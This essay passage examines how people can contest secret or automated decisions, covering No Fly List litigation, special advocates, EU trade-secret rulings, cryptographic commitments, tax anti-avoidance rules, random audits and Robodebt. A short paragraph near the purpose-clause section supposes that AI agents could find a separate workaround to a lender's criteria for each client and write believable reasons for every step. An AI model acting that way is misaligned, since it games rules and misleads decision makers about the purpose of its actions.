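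Four American citizens argued that this was still unfair. Three had received fairly detailed allegations, such as weapons training in Somalia. The fourth learned only that the government was concerned about why he had gone to Yemen in 2010. The Ninth Circuit held that the government may withhold a reason only if it is classified and truly affects national security, and if the government cannot safely do anything to reduce the unfairness, such as writing an unclassified summary or showing the evidence to a lawyer with a security clearance.

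All four men lost anyway. The judges didn't require a lawyer with a security clearance, partly because nothing in the record showed that any of the men had one. They also thought more disclosure wouldn't have helped, since the government had already given most of its reasons. That argument fits the three detailed letters much better than the fourth. According to the ACLU (2019), which represented the men, none had ever faced criminal charges, and each had been unable to fly for more than nine years.

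Even a vague reason is better than none. The government told another man, Tarhuni, that it was concerned about his travel to Libya in 2011 and 2012. He replied with a detailed account of what he had done there, which helped persuade the government to take him off the list. Another appeals court, the D.C. Circuit, mentions his case in its April 2026 ruling in *Khalid v. Transportation Security Administration*, reproduced on FindLaw.

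Saad bin Khalid, the American citizen who brought that case, had less information. The government said it was concerned about his association with an unnamed terrorist organisation and about how candid he had been in an FBI interview in 2012, when he was 16 or 17. He denied the association and said he had answered truthfully as far as he could remember. He suspected that the allegations came from his estranged mother, but he couldn't confirm it. The judges read the sealed evidence without showing it to him or his lawyer, said that courts should be highly deferential about facts in this field, and ruled against him. They were the only independent people who saw that evidence, but their job was to decide the case, and nobody who had seen the whole file was there to argue that it was wrong.

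Khalid also had trouble finding a court that could give him a full remedy. In the D.C. Circuit's *Khalid v. Blanche* (2026), decided the same day, the majority held that he couldn't challenge his place on the wider watchlist in a lower court while the No Fly order stood. Winning there would have taken him off the No Fly List too, and only an appeals court may overturn that order. But an appeals court reviewing a No Fly order has no power over the Center, which put him on both lists. Judge Pillard dissented, and the Tampa Free Press's *Court Bars Watchlist Challenge While No Fly Status Stands* quotes her argument that it made no sense to protect a one-off TSA order by blocking review of the Center's decision.

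### Special advocates in Britain and Canada

Britain and Canada use special advocates, which Khalid's hearing lacked. A special advocate is an independent lawyer with a security clearance who reads the secret evidence and represents the excluded person's interests in the closed part of the case. Britain introduced special advocates in 1997 for deportation cases involving national security, and in 2013 Parliament allowed closed hearings in ordinary civil claims as well. Canada adopted its present system in 2008, after its Supreme Court struck down a procedure in which nobody tested the secret evidence on behalf of the person facing removal.

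A special advocate first argues that the government could safely disclose more of the material, then challenges whatever remains secret, for example by cross-examining an intelligence officer about an unreliable source. Either step could have helped Khalid if a source really was a relative with a grudge.

A special advocate can't discuss the secret evidence with the person it concerns. The two can talk freely until the advocate reads it. After that, the person can still write to the advocate, but the advocate needs permission from the court or tribunal to reply. In Britain the government also learns of any such request and can object. British special advocates have said that they rarely ask, because the request would show the government what they were thinking. They have also complained of late disclosure and of having no practical way to call expert witnesses. In 2011 dozens of them told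 ministers that closed proceedings were inherently unfair.

The advocate also isn't her lawyer in the usual sense. Under British law he is not responsible to her, and under Canadian law they have no solicitor-client relationship, so she can't dismiss him if she thinks he is doing badly.

Courts have tried to fix this by requiring more disclosure at the start. In 2009 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. One sentence about a trip to Yemen would probably fail that test, because it doesn't say what the man is supposed to have done there. This protection doesn't cover every closed case in Britain. Canada's Supreme Court upheld the Canadian system in 2014, but said the person must always receive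 a minimum of information and judges should be generous in letting advocates communicate.

A simpler remedy for routine decisions would be a long standard questionnaire. An advocate could go through it with Ruth before opening her file, covering her devices, addresses, recent travel and anyone who shares her accounts. Everyone would get the same questions, so the questions would reveal little about the filter, and the advocate would already have her answer about the library. This would work less well for Khalid, because the allegation against him might concern any conversation over several years, and no questionnaire could cover them all.

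### Trade secrets in the EU

When companies refuse to explain an automated decision, they usually want to protect a trade secret. The leading EU case began when an Austrian mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a contract for 10 euros a month, after Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her credit automatically. The data protection authority ordered Dun & Bradstreet to explain the logic of the assessment, and the firm replied that this was a trade secret. The information it had already given her made little sense, because her score suggested very good credit.

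In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used and how, so that she can contest the result. A complex formula or a description of every step wouldn't be enough, because most people couldn't follow either. It might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The firm would also have to explain why its actual assessment differed from the score it had sent her.

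That still lets companies pick a convenient counterfactual, although CK has a separate right to see the data and check that they are correct.

If a company says that an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court. The authority or court then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person who asked for the explanation may see, which could be all of the information, part of it or perhaps only a description. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever a trade secret was at stake, but the Court of Justice of the EU ruled that a country can't decide such cases in advance.

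This stops a company from deciding for itself what to keep secret. The Austrian court had also asked what rights CK should have if only officials saw the material, but the answer didn't specify them. No one is required to argue her side in the closed review, so she depends on an official who may have hundreds of other files and no expertise in credit scoring. The Austrian court itself had needed an outside expert to work out what the firm should disclose.

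### Proving that a hidden rule was applied

Cryptography can take over one part of the intermediary's job, checking that the lender used the rule it claims to use. The earlier lender approves an applicant if twice her years in her job plus her savings in thousands of euros is at least 10. Suppose it keeps the weights, 2 and 1, secret.

Before it accepts applications, the lender publishes a commitment to each weight. A commitment works like a sealed envelope, because nobody can read the number inside and the lender can't swap it later. To seal a weight w, the lender picks a secret random number r and publishes

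C = g^w × h^r

where g and h are public numbers, chosen so that nobody knows how they are related, and all results are remainders after division by a huge prime number.

An applicant with two years in her job and 1,000 euros can then combine the two envelopes herself:

C₁² × C₂ = g^(2w₁ + w₂) × h^(2r₁ + r₂)

The result is a sealed envelope that contains her total. The lender opens only this envelope, by telling her the total, which is 5, and the combined random number. She puts both into the formula and checks that the output matches the envelope. It wouldn't match if the lender had used different weights for her.

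The applicant learns her total but not the weights. Two applicants could still work out both weights by pooling their totals. The lender can prevent this by hiding the total too and using a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces the applicant that the total in the envelope is below 10 and reveals nothing else. Similar but more complicated proofs exist for decision trees and neural networks.

A valid proof shows only that the lender applied the rule it had committed to to certain data. If Ruth's file still lists a loan she has repaid, the decision will be wrong even though the proof is valid. The rule may also be unfair. An employer could prove that Maria's score would have been the same under another name, but a rule that ignores names can still penalise her for her graduation year. The commitment must also be public, or the lender could give each applicant a different one. No proof covers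 what happens outside the calculation, such as a manager overruling the score.

An ordinary computer does the arithmetic for a scorecard like this one in a fraction of a second, so computing time is no excuse in 2026. Large models are much harder to handle. In 2024 a system called zkLLM needed up to 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters, and the best current models are probably far larger. That delay is acceptable for a contested job application but not for every post on a social network. An organisation could commit to its model in advance and produce proofs only for decisions that people challenge. It is harder to give applicants software they trust and to find someone to check the input data.

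An inspector with good records can check more than a proof covers. In *Contestable Black Boxes* (2020), Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues propose that an organisation translate its legal duties into precise conditions and test a decision against them when somebody contests it. Their example is Lufthansa, whose pricing algorithm raised fares by up to 30% after a competitor went bankrupt. One condition might be that the airline must sell all its cheaper seats before it offers more expensive ones. An inspector could check this from the sales records without learning how the algorithm sets prices. The method needs complete records and the version of the system that made the decision, and it suits clear rules better than vague duties such as treating people fairly. The inspector also has to trust the records, though publishing a commitment to them at the time would make them harder to rewrite.

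### Who appoints, pays and staffs the intermediary

The public can't see what an intermediary sees, so it can't easily tell whether the intermediary is doing its job. A government that dislikes a watchdog's findings can also replace the people who produce them. The US Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, whose members can read classified files, published the report that gave the size of the terrorist watchlist. It also helped to expose violations of Section 702, a surveillance law under which the FBI has admitted improper searches for Americans' information. In January 2025 the White House told three of the board's four members to resign or face dismissal, The Record reported. The board needs three members to start an inquiry. By April 2026 it had one member, who issued a report supporting the surveillance powers, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702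 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). She may be right, but the public can't read the classified evidence, so it has to rely on her independence.

An auditor whom a lender chooses and pays each year may lose the next contract if he writes a harsh report. The best evidence comes from a two-year experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, which Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues published in 2013. Auditors hired by the factories often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. When the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings, the auditors reported more honestly and the factories polluted less. Audits of a lender's fraud filter could work the same way, with the lender paying through a levy but not choosing the auditor. British financial firms similarly pay for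 the ombudsman that judges them but can't choose a different one.

Even an independent and loyal intermediary needs time and expertise. Jin and Salehi (2024), in *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, interviewed 17 people who work in or with American public defenders' offices about challenging software such as facial recognition and DNA analysis. These offices represent defendants who can't afford a lawyer. Defenders struggled to find experts who were available and willing to help, and their offices couldn't afford to hire enough of their own. Jin and Salehi cite a survey in which almost three quarters of county offices exceeded the recommended maximum of 400 minor or 150 serious cases per lawyer per year. In New Orleans, some defenders had about seven minutes per client, which is too little time to make much use of a right to inspect source code.

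Several interviewees had also won permission to examine the software properly, but the prosecution or the company then withdrew the evidence. The withdrawal may well have helped the client, but it meant that nobody tested the software and the next defendant's lawyer had to start again.

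## Tax anti-avoidance rules as a model for public rules that resist gaming

Decision subjects need an intermediary only if part of the decision rule has to stay secret. A decision maker can instead publish the whole rule without promising that everyone who satisfies it will get the benefit. Governments have long done this with taxes, because tax law is public and companies pay skilled advisers to look for gaps in it. Many countries add a general anti-avoidance rule to their detailed tax rules, which cancels the benefits of arrangements that comply with the wording of the rules but defeat their purpose.

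Despite its name, a general anti-avoidance rule is a standard, like the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions, because it leaves a lot to judgment. It applies on top of the detailed tax rules, which are easier to predict and exploit.

Canada adopted a general anti-avoidance rule in 1988 because closing gaps one at a time had failed. In *Deans Knight Income Corp. v. Canada* (2023), the Supreme Court of Canada describes a "cycle of action and reaction" in which advisers found a gap, Parliament closed it, and the longer rules contained new gaps. In 1985–86, corporate tax revenue was 1.2 billion Canadian dollars below forecast, largely because companies had made unexpected use of past losses. A lender that keeps retraining its model against the latest trick has the same problem. But a broadly worded rule does not guarantee success. Cassidy (2018) describes how Canada and other countries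 had found their earlier general provisions ineffective against sophisticated schemes.

### How Deans Knight used another company's losses

Forbes Medi-Tech, a Canadian drug research and food additive company, had built up about $90 million in unused losses and other tax deductions and credits by the end of 2007. A Canadian company can use old losses to reduce the tax on later profits. Forbes had no profits and was running out of cash, so its losses were valuable only to someone with profits to offset.

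Parliament had tried to prevent that trade. If someone acquires control of a company, section 111(5) of the tax code stops the company from using its old losses unless it carries on the same or a similar business. Control generally means owning enough shares to elect most of the directors.

Matco, a venture capital firm, therefore avoided buying a majority of the votes. It paid $3 million for a debenture, a kind of loan, that it could convert into 35% of the voting shares and all the non-voting shares, which together made up 79% of the company's equity. Matco also guaranteed that Forbes's new parent company would get at least $800,000 for the remaining shares. The parent received about $3.8 million in total, or roughly 4 cents for each dollar of deductions.

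Forbes moved its old business to the parent, which left a shell with little except its tax deductions. Without Matco's consent, the shell could not issue shares, pay dividends or do anything except pursue a business opportunity that Matco would find. Matco's managing director bought 100 shares through his own company, partly so that the contract would not count as a unanimous shareholder agreement, because such an agreement could have given Matco legal control.

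In March 2009 the shell, renamed Deans Knight, raised $100 million from investors and put it into high-yield corporate debt. Over four years it deducted nearly $65 million of the old losses and credits from its new income. The tax authority refused the deductions. Deans Knight Income Corporation (2023) reported that about $21.6 million in tax was at stake. The company had paid this amount in advance in 2014 to limit interest, and could not recover it after the court ruled against the company.

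### The Canadian test

Both sides agreed that nobody had acquired control and that Deans Knight had complied with the text of section 111(5). The dispute was over whether the general anti-avoidance rule in section 245 applied. That rule applies only if there is a tax benefit, the benefit comes from an avoidance transaction, and the transaction abuses the tax provisions it relies on. The tax benefit here was the deductions, and an avoidance transaction at the time meant one not carried out primarily for a genuine non-tax purpose.

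Only abuse was still in dispute. To decide it, the court separated the means Parliament had chosen in section 111(5), voting control, from the reason for the rule, which was to stop outsiders from taking over a company to use its losses against the income of a different business, for the benefit of new shareholders. Deans Knight had new assets, new shareholders and a new business, and Matco had gained by contract most of what a controlling shareholder would have had. Seven judges found this abusive.

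Justice Côté argued in dissent that Parliament knew about looser tests of control and deliberately chose a test based on votes. She reasoned that if lawmakers leave a highly foreseeable gap open, they probably meant to, and using it shouldn't count as abuse. The majority seems right about this particular shell, which kept nothing from its former business except the tax deductions. But her point matters for anyone who borrows the idea, because a lender that has known about a trick for years and never mentioned it has a weak case for suddenly calling it abusive.

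Parliament made the rule stricter in 2024. Under the current text of the Government of Canada's *Income Tax Act* (1985), the rule can apply if the tax benefit was one of the main purposes of a transaction. A serious lack of economic substance now tends to indicate abuse. Signs of such a lack include an unchanged chance of profit and risk of loss, or an expected tax benefit larger than the expected return from everything else. The Act also sets a penalty, generally 25% of the extra tax. Taxpayers avoid the penalty if they disclosed the transaction under the reporting rules, or if they reasonably relied on published guidance or a court decision about an almost identical transaction.

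### The British test and its advisory panel

The British rule is narrower. In 2011, a study group led by the barrister Graham Aaronson recommended that it target only abusive schemes (HMRC, 2020). Under the *Finance Act 2013*, the tax authority, HMRC, must first show that a tax advantage was the main purpose, or one of the main purposes, of an arrangement. It must then show that entering into the arrangement "cannot reasonably be regarded as a reasonable course of action".

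Under what tax lawyers call the double reasonableness test, a judge who thinks an arrangement unreasonable must still let it stand if a sensible person could think it reasonable. The judge considers whether the results fit the policy behind the tax provisions, whether any steps were contrived or abnormal, and whether the aim was to exploit a shortcoming in the law. Following an established practice that HMRC had accepted counts in the taxpayer's favour.

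Before HMRC can declare a tax arrangement abusive, it must refer that arrangement, or an equivalent one, to an independent advisory panel and wait for its opinions, according to HMRC's *GAAR Advisory Panel Terms of Reference 2018*. ICAS's *Dirty dozen* explains that three panel members consider each case and normally respond within 60 days of receiving all the material. Their opinions don't bind HMRC, but a court must take them into account.

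If HMRC goes ahead, it cancels the advantage through adjustments that must be "just and reasonable". The taxpayer can appeal, and HMRC has to prove that the arrangement was abusive and that the adjustments are fair. Since 2016 taxpayers who claimed the advantage in a return have also faced a penalty of 60% of its value.

Aaronson saw the double test as a way to give taxpayers the benefit of the doubt. Tax Journal (2012) noted that the burden of proof alone probably matters only when the two sides' cases are evenly balanced, so most of the protection has to come from the wording of the test. Deans Knight would have had a better chance in Britain. A Canadian trial judge and a Supreme Court justice both thought its arrangement wasn't abusive, which is some evidence that a reasonable person could hold that view, although they were applying a different test.

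### The American doctrine

In the United States, judges developed the economic substance doctrine over many decades, and Congress wrote it into the tax code in 2010. Where the doctrine is relevant, a taxpayer gets the tax benefits of a transaction only if the transaction both meaningfully changes the taxpayer's economic position apart from tax and serves a substantial non-tax purpose of the taxpayer.

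The April 2026 ruling against the telecoms company Liberty Global was the first federal appellate decision on the 2010 text, according to *Tenth Circuit Upholds Controversial Application of the Economic Substance Doctrine in Liberty Global*, by McElroy, Forst and colleagues. The company had noticed a mismatch in the 2017 tax reform and went through sixteen versions of Project Soy, its plan to exploit it. Over four days in December 2018, it created $4.8 billion of earnings on paper for a Belgian subsidiary. It then transferred the subsidiary to its own British parent and used the paper earnings to claim a $2.4 billion deduction against the gain. When it sued for a refund of about $110 million, it admitted that the steps that created the earnings had not changed its economic position or served a substantial non-tax purpose.

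The Tenth Circuit's *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States of America* (2026) shows how a general anti-avoidance rule can supplement a specific one. The Treasury had tried to close a gap in the tax code with a retroactive regulation, but the trial court struck it down because the government had skipped public consultation. The appeals court relied on the general anti-avoidance doctrine instead. Two of the three judges held that the doctrine applies when taxpayers use the code mechanically to get a benefit that Congress did not intend.

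Judge Eid, the third judge, thought this gave the government "a blank check". On her reading, a court must first look at earlier cases to decide whether the doctrine is relevant to that kind of transaction, and only then apply the two-part test. Some tax breaks deliberately reward transactions that make no economic sense without them, so failing the test doesn't always show that Congress would object. The US Tax Court had also required a separate decision on relevance in 2025. In August, the Tenth Circuit refused to rehear *Liberty Global, Inc. v. United States* (2026), with three of twelve judges in favour of a rehearing, so the disagreement remains.

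### How much difference the rules make

There is little direct evidence that general anti-avoidance rules reduce avoidance. The Supreme Court of Canada decided six cases under section 245 between 2005 and 2023, and the government won four. International Tax Review's *Boost for HMRC after first GAAR ruling* reports that the British panel's first opinion also favoured the tax authority. These results don't measure deterrence, because authorities choose which arrangements to challenge, and arrangements that companies abandon never reach a court. A lack of cases doesn't show whether a rule deters avoidance either.

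The incentives are easier to work out. Suppose an arrangement saves an amount of tax T, the authority has a chance q of finding it and defeating it, and the penalty is a share s of the tax. Leaving aside interest and advisers' fees, the arrangement is worth trying if

(1 − q) × T > q × s × T, which is the same as q < 1 / (1 + s)

With no penalty, an avoidance arrangement is worth trying unless it is certain to be defeated. With Canada's 25% penalty, it stops being worthwhile once the chance of defeat reaches 80%, and with Britain's 60% penalty, it stops at 62.5%. Both thresholds are still high, given that an authority must first notice the arrangement.

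In Deans Knight, for example, the prospectus warned investors that the tax authority might successfully challenge the deductions, and they still bought $100 million of shares. The general rule then carried no penalty of its own, so losing mostly meant paying the tax, interest and legal costs. The exemption for disclosed transactions is a sensible addition because people who disclose an arrangement give up the chance of going unnoticed in exchange for a smaller loss if they are wrong.

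### Uncertainty and official discretion

People should be able to know the law before they act, and a general rule makes this harder. Courts in Britain and Canada have long accepted that taxpayers may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. A general rule still allows most tax planning, but nobody can say exactly which planning it forbids. Deans Knight's lawyer told *Canadian Lawyer* that taxpayers now face "a mountain of uncertainty". Advisers to companies that avoid tax have an interest in this argument, but the Deans Knight case did go through three courts and was not settled until fourteen years after the share sale.

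The stronger complaint is that officials refuse to explain how they will use their discretion. National Taxpayers Union Foundation (2026), which supported Liberty Global in court, objected that the Internal Revenue Service had set no guidelines on when it would invoke the economic substance doctrine and was regulating by litigation. The foundation's litigation director expects the agency to be more aggressive after the ruling, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Liberty Global Seen Boosting IRS on Economic Substance Doctrine* (2026).

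Britain and Canada have done more to limit this problem. *Examining HMRC's GAAR guidance* (Tax Journal, 2013) reports that the original British guidance ran to 171 pages with 41 worked examples, and asks how much the guidance helps someone whose plan isn't among them. The panel's published opinions add real cases, though *Tax Adviser* has called for a broader range. In Canada, taxpayers can ask for an advance ruling. When the rule changed in 2024, an official memo confirmed that the answers to all the tax authority's published examples stayed the same (Ton-That, 2024, *2024-1008251I7 IC 88-2 and new GAAR*).

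Confining the rule to abusive cases also helps. The Canadian court noted that these cases generally involve carefully planned transactions and professional advice, and don't concern most taxpayers. The main advantage over secrecy is that a published credit threshold backed by a general rule creates doubt mainly for people who are already looking for a way around it, while a hidden threshold leaves every applicant guessing, including those who would never game it.

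### A purpose clause for the lender

The case for using this device in automated decisions is an argument by analogy, and tax law has had advantages that a lender lacks, such as a legislature and specialist courts. Still, the lender could publish all its criteria, including the debt limit of 40% of income, and add one clause:

*We may disregard a change to your finances if getting this loan was one of its main purposes and it clearly leaves you no better able to repay.*

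The clause gives the right results for the three applicants who returned with a debt share of 38%.

| | Made the change to get the loan | Change defeats the purpose of the limit | Debt share the lender uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth corrected her file | Yes | No | 38% |
| Omar sold his car and repaid the loan | Yes | No | 38% |
| Keith moved the debt to his brother | Yes | Yes | 45% |

All three acted to get the loan, so motive alone can't separate them. The lender adds Keith's 210 euros a month back to his debts and judges him on the new total. Cancelling the advantage is enough, so the lender doesn't ban him or call him a fraudster.

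A clause like this needs a stated purpose for each criterion. The lender can explain that it limits debt because borrowers need money left over for repayments. It can't give a similar reason for marking down people who apply after midnight, since it knows only that they have defaulted more often. Someone who waits until morning doesn't defeat any purpose the lender could name, so the lender should have to accept the change or drop the feature. Many features in a learned model would fail this requirement. To prevent the lender from inventing purposes afterwards, it should have to publish them in advance, preferably with a regulator's approval.

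Applying a purpose clause also requires evidence that a change was artificial. Liberty Global left sixteen drafts and a codename as evidence, but Keith may have made only one phone call. The effect on his finances is better evidence. If his bank statements show 210 euros a month going to his brother, his financial position hasn't changed. The lender could also ask every applicant whether they have borrowed from anyone to repay a listed debt, and Keith would then have to admit the arrangement or lie. Lying would be ordinary fraud, so the lender wouldn't need a purpose clause to act on it. If he pays his brother in cash and lies about it, the lender won't catch him with the clause.

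The lender should carry the burden of proof, and something like the double reasonableness test should protect doubtful cases. Suppose Keith's brother has agreed to wait for his money if Keith loses his job. A bank wouldn't do that, so Keith may be somewhat safer to lend to than before. If a sensible person could see the change as a real improvement, the lender should accept it.

Somebody other than the lender has to decide disputes. In tax, Parliament writes the rules, an authority applies them and a court settles disputes. A lender would do all three jobs and profit from the outcome, so it could use the clause to refuse anyone it disliked. An ombudsman could hear the disputes and publish anonymous summaries, which would give later applicants the kind of examples that British taxpayers get from the panel.

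An applicant must be able to challenge a finding that a change was artificial. The lender should tell Keith which change it disregarded and why, and let him respond before it refuses him. This explanation won't help him game the rule, because he already knows the rule and what he did. Speed matters more here than in tax, because someone buying a home needs an answer in weeks, while Deans Knight could carry on its business as it waited for a ruling.

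General anti-avoidance rules only take benefits away. A fair version for automated decisions would also let an applicant show that she meets the purpose of a criterion even if she doesn't meet its literal terms, for example because a large debt payment ends next month. It also wouldn't penalise job applicants who change their names to escape a bias in the software, since doing so doesn't defeat any legitimate purpose.

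### Few large cases or many small ones

These safeguards cost money. Having three courts study one arrangement made sense with $21.6 million at stake. Suppose a lender spends 80 euros of staff time checking whether an applicant's change was artificial, and a quarter of the changes it checks are. Each artificial change it finds then costs 320 euros. Applicants like Keith default in 10 cases out of 100, instead of the 4 their figures suggest. If a default costs the lender 2,000 euros, catching one such applicant saves 120 euros on average, so the checks aren't worth it. If a default costs 20,000 euros, the average saving is 1,200 euros and the checks are worthwhile. For small loans, the lender does better to choose criteria that are hard to fake.

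A purpose clause works best against a few organisations that keep records, can be traced and have a lot to lose, such as the professional representatives who bring complaints to Britain's financial ombudsman. If one of these firms split itself into several companies to get more free cases, the clause would let the ombudsman count them as one, unless the split had some other real purpose. The ombudsman deals with only a few hundred representatives and can look up who owns them. A purpose clause would be much harder to apply to thousands of anonymous accounts that report a journalist, because the platform would have to establish each reporter's motive without knowing who they are.

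Small cases can be handled together if they come from the same source. In Britain, HMRC can use one panel opinion against equivalent arrangements, so it doesn't need a thousand opinions when an adviser sells the same scheme to a thousand clients. A lender could ask the ombudsman for one ruling on a debt-moving scheme that an app sells to its users, as long as each user could still argue that her own case was different.

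AI agents may weaken this shortcut. An agent could read the published criteria, find a separate workaround for each client and write a believable reason for every step. The lender would then have no common scheme to rule on and could learn very little from evidence of motive. It would have to rely on effects, which an agent can't change by writing. If money still goes from Keith's account to his brother each month, Keith has no more left for repayments than before.

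## From individual appeals to challenges against the whole system

An organiser of appeals chooses which decisions to contest, when to file and how often. They can submit only their strongest cases, or file 10,000 weak ones in the week before a holiday. They lose those choices if an auditor selects decisions at random. Filing the same argument repeatedly also doesn't help them if the question is whether the rule itself is lawful, because 10,000 copies of an argument are no stronger than one. These are reasons for systemic contestation, which means challenging a decision rule or its pattern of results as a whole. The lawsuit that ended SyRI, the Dutch fraud-detection system, was one such challenge.

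### What appeals leave out

The best-known version of this argument is about social media. In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, the legal scholar evelyn douek (2022) objects to treating a platform as a court that rules on one post after another. Douek argues that the most important choices come earlier, when a platform designs its detection software or decides how widely to spread certain posts. Giving users ever more rights of appeal produces "accountability theatre" without changing those choices.

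Appeals also come from an unrepresentative group. Talking to Hendrix (2022) on *The Sunday Show*, Douek cited figures from the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against Facebook's decisions. People whose own posts Facebook had removed filed 20 times as many appeals as people who wanted someone else's post removed. The gap exists because people care more about their own posts, and surely not because Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. A platform that learned only from appeals would therefore hear very little from the targets of abuse.

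Douek proposes that platforms publish plans for enforcing their rules, submit to audits, and separate the staff who apply the rules from those who lobby governments or pursue growth. In *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, Kate Klonick agrees that moderation is a system but disagrees that we must choose between old and new remedies. She argues that individual decisions are part of the system, and that dismissing them endangers protections that took years to win. She adds that audits and compliance reports can become theatre too.

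Individual appeals are worth keeping for two further reasons. Stewart defends access to evidence mainly as a matter of fairness, because people deserve a chance to answer a decision that harms them, whether or not their answer changes the result. The people affected also know things that no file contains. An auditor who read only Ruth's record, with the repaid loan still on it, would conclude that the refusal was correct.

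### The arithmetic of a random audit

Suppose the lender makes 100,000 decisions a year and gets 10,000 of them wrong. An auditor draws 400 at random, investigates each one properly and finds 40 wrong, or 10%. The usual margin of error, wide enough to include the true rate in about 95 audits out of 100, is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 400) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. The auditor can say that the lender gets between 7% and 13% of its decisions wrong. The number of appeals doesn't appear in the formula, so the margin is the same whether nobody appeals or 10,000 people do. The total number of decisions hardly matters either, and a platform that makes 100 million would need no larger sample.

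Suppose 2,000 people appeal in an ordinary year and 1,000 of them are right. The uphold rate is 50%, five times the true error rate, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Then a campaign adds 10,000 appeals, and the reviewers decide every one correctly.

| Evidence | Share found wrong |
|---|---|
| Random audit of 400 decisions | 10%, give or take 3 points |
| 2,000 ordinary appeals | 50% |
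| Ordinary appeals plus 10,000 without merit | 8% |
| Ordinary appeals plus 10,000, of which 9,000 have merit | 83% |

The lender's decisions are the same in every row, yet after the worthless campaign it could cite the fall from 50% to 8% as proof that it had improved. The misleading figure also looks more precise than the audit's, because a random sample of 12,000 appeals would have a margin of error of only half a point.

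An adversary can still distort an audit by submitting fake applications. If someone submits 50,000 of them and the lender rightly refuses them all, the share of wrong decisions falls from 10% to 6.7% without helping any real applicant. A lender could even submit the fake applications itself. The auditor should therefore sample only from applicants whose existence somebody has confirmed.

Random samples are also bad at finding rare faults. A fault that affects one decision in 1,000 would harm 100 of the lender's applicants a year, but a sample of 400 would miss it about two times in three. A few appeals from those 100 people could reveal it. The auditor can draw extra cases from a small group, but needs a reason to look there first.

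### How an organisation can game its own audit

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals decides disputes over veterans' benefits, mostly for disabilities. For years its quality team reviewed a random 5% of draft decisions. If the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. In *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues used more than 500,000 cases to test whether the reviews worked. Because the Board chose the cases at random, any later difference between reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have come from the review, but the reviewed decisions fared no better on appeal.

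The Board nevertheless told Congress that 91% to 95% of its decisions were accurate. Two of the researchers, Daniel Ho and David Marcus, explain in SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer* that the figure was so high because the Board's quality team found defective reasoning at one-sixth the rate that the court hearing appeals from the Board did for the same decisions. If auditors notice only one error in six, a true error rate of 10% appears to be about 1.7%, and a larger sample makes that estimate more precise without correcting the bias.

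When veterans appealed decisions that the team had passed as error-free, the court reversed or sent back about three quarters of them. This rate can't be applied to all the passed decisions, because veterans with strong grounds are more likely to appeal. But without those individual appeals, the researchers would have had no court rulings to compare with the Board's own figure.

The Board had an obvious motive to score well, because its performance measures affected its funding (Stanford News, *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System*, 2019). The federal audit office, GAO, also found shortfalls in how the Board calculated its accuracy rate. Even when cases are selected at random, an organisation that defines what counts as an error can still skew the result. An outsider should both write that definition and carry out the audit.

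### Robodebt

From about July 2015, the Australian government used an automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people who had been overpaid social security. It took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly over the period the record covered, and compared the result with what the person had reported each fortnight. Suppose a student earned 1,200 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half, when she had no work. The software would treat her as having earned $600 every fortnight, so she would appear to have hidden income. Unless she could prove otherwise, the government would demand repayment.

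Many people successfully challenged these debts at a tribunal. Kyrou (2024), in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*, reports that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal's first tier questioned the legal basis of income averaging in 431 decisions and accepted the method in about 114. In March 2017 one of its members, Terry Carney, asked the responsible department to address the legal questions directly. The department's submission didn't consider whether the method was lawful, and Carney ruled that averaging was unlawful.

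The department didn't appeal. The first tier didn't publish its decisions, but the second tier, which would have heard an appeal, usually did. When another adverse ruling came up in May 2018, the department received a recommendation not to contest it, because doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". Decision makers, like filers, can therefore steer individual appeals by choosing which rulings to contest. Successful applicants escaped their own debts, but the department kept sending demands to everyone else.

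In 2019 Deanna Amato challenged her debt in open court with help from Victoria Legal Aid, and the government conceded that averaged tax data alone could not establish a debt. Lawyers filed a class action on 19 November, and that month the government stopped relying on averaging alone. Amato's case was also an individual one, yet BTW Media treats it as what prompted the government to stop. Publicity therefore seems to have mattered at least as much as the number of people bringing challenges.

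Collective remedies then reached people who had never appealed. *Rewinding Robodebt* (Browne and Brumby-Rendell, 2020) reports that by October 2020 the government was refunding $721 million to 373,000 people. That is more than 800 people for each of the tribunal's 431 critical decisions. In June 2021 the Federal Court approved a class settlement of $112 million. A Royal Commission, a public inquiry with strong powers, began in August 2022 and reported in July 2023. It made public thousands of documents, many new to the claimants' lawyers, including evidence of what officials had known.

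Two members of the class then applied to reopen the settlement. On 23 June 2026 the judge approved up to $475 million in further compensation (Beach 2026, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*). This came more than nine years after Carney's ruling, which shows that systemic remedies can be very slow. SBS reports that about 125,000 people have registered for a share.

Australia has since replaced the tribunal. Kyrou explains that the new one must publish decisions with significant legal conclusions, and that its president must inform ministers of systemic problems. The president can also send a test case to a senior panel, where the government agency must take part. Kyrou acknowledges that an agency could still avoid a ruling by offering the applicant a generous settlement, but the president can refer the same problem to a separate council, which can investigate without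 an applicant. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) also wanted independent experts to have access to the government's algorithms, and a public body to audit automated decisions.

### Mass arbitration

In the United States, individual claims have sometimes served as a systemic challenge. Many companies' contracts require customers and workers to take disputes to private arbitration one at a time, which prevents class actions. The companies often have to pay most of the fees, so that people with small claims can afford to bring them. Lawyers realised that they could recruit thousands of claimants and file all their claims at once.

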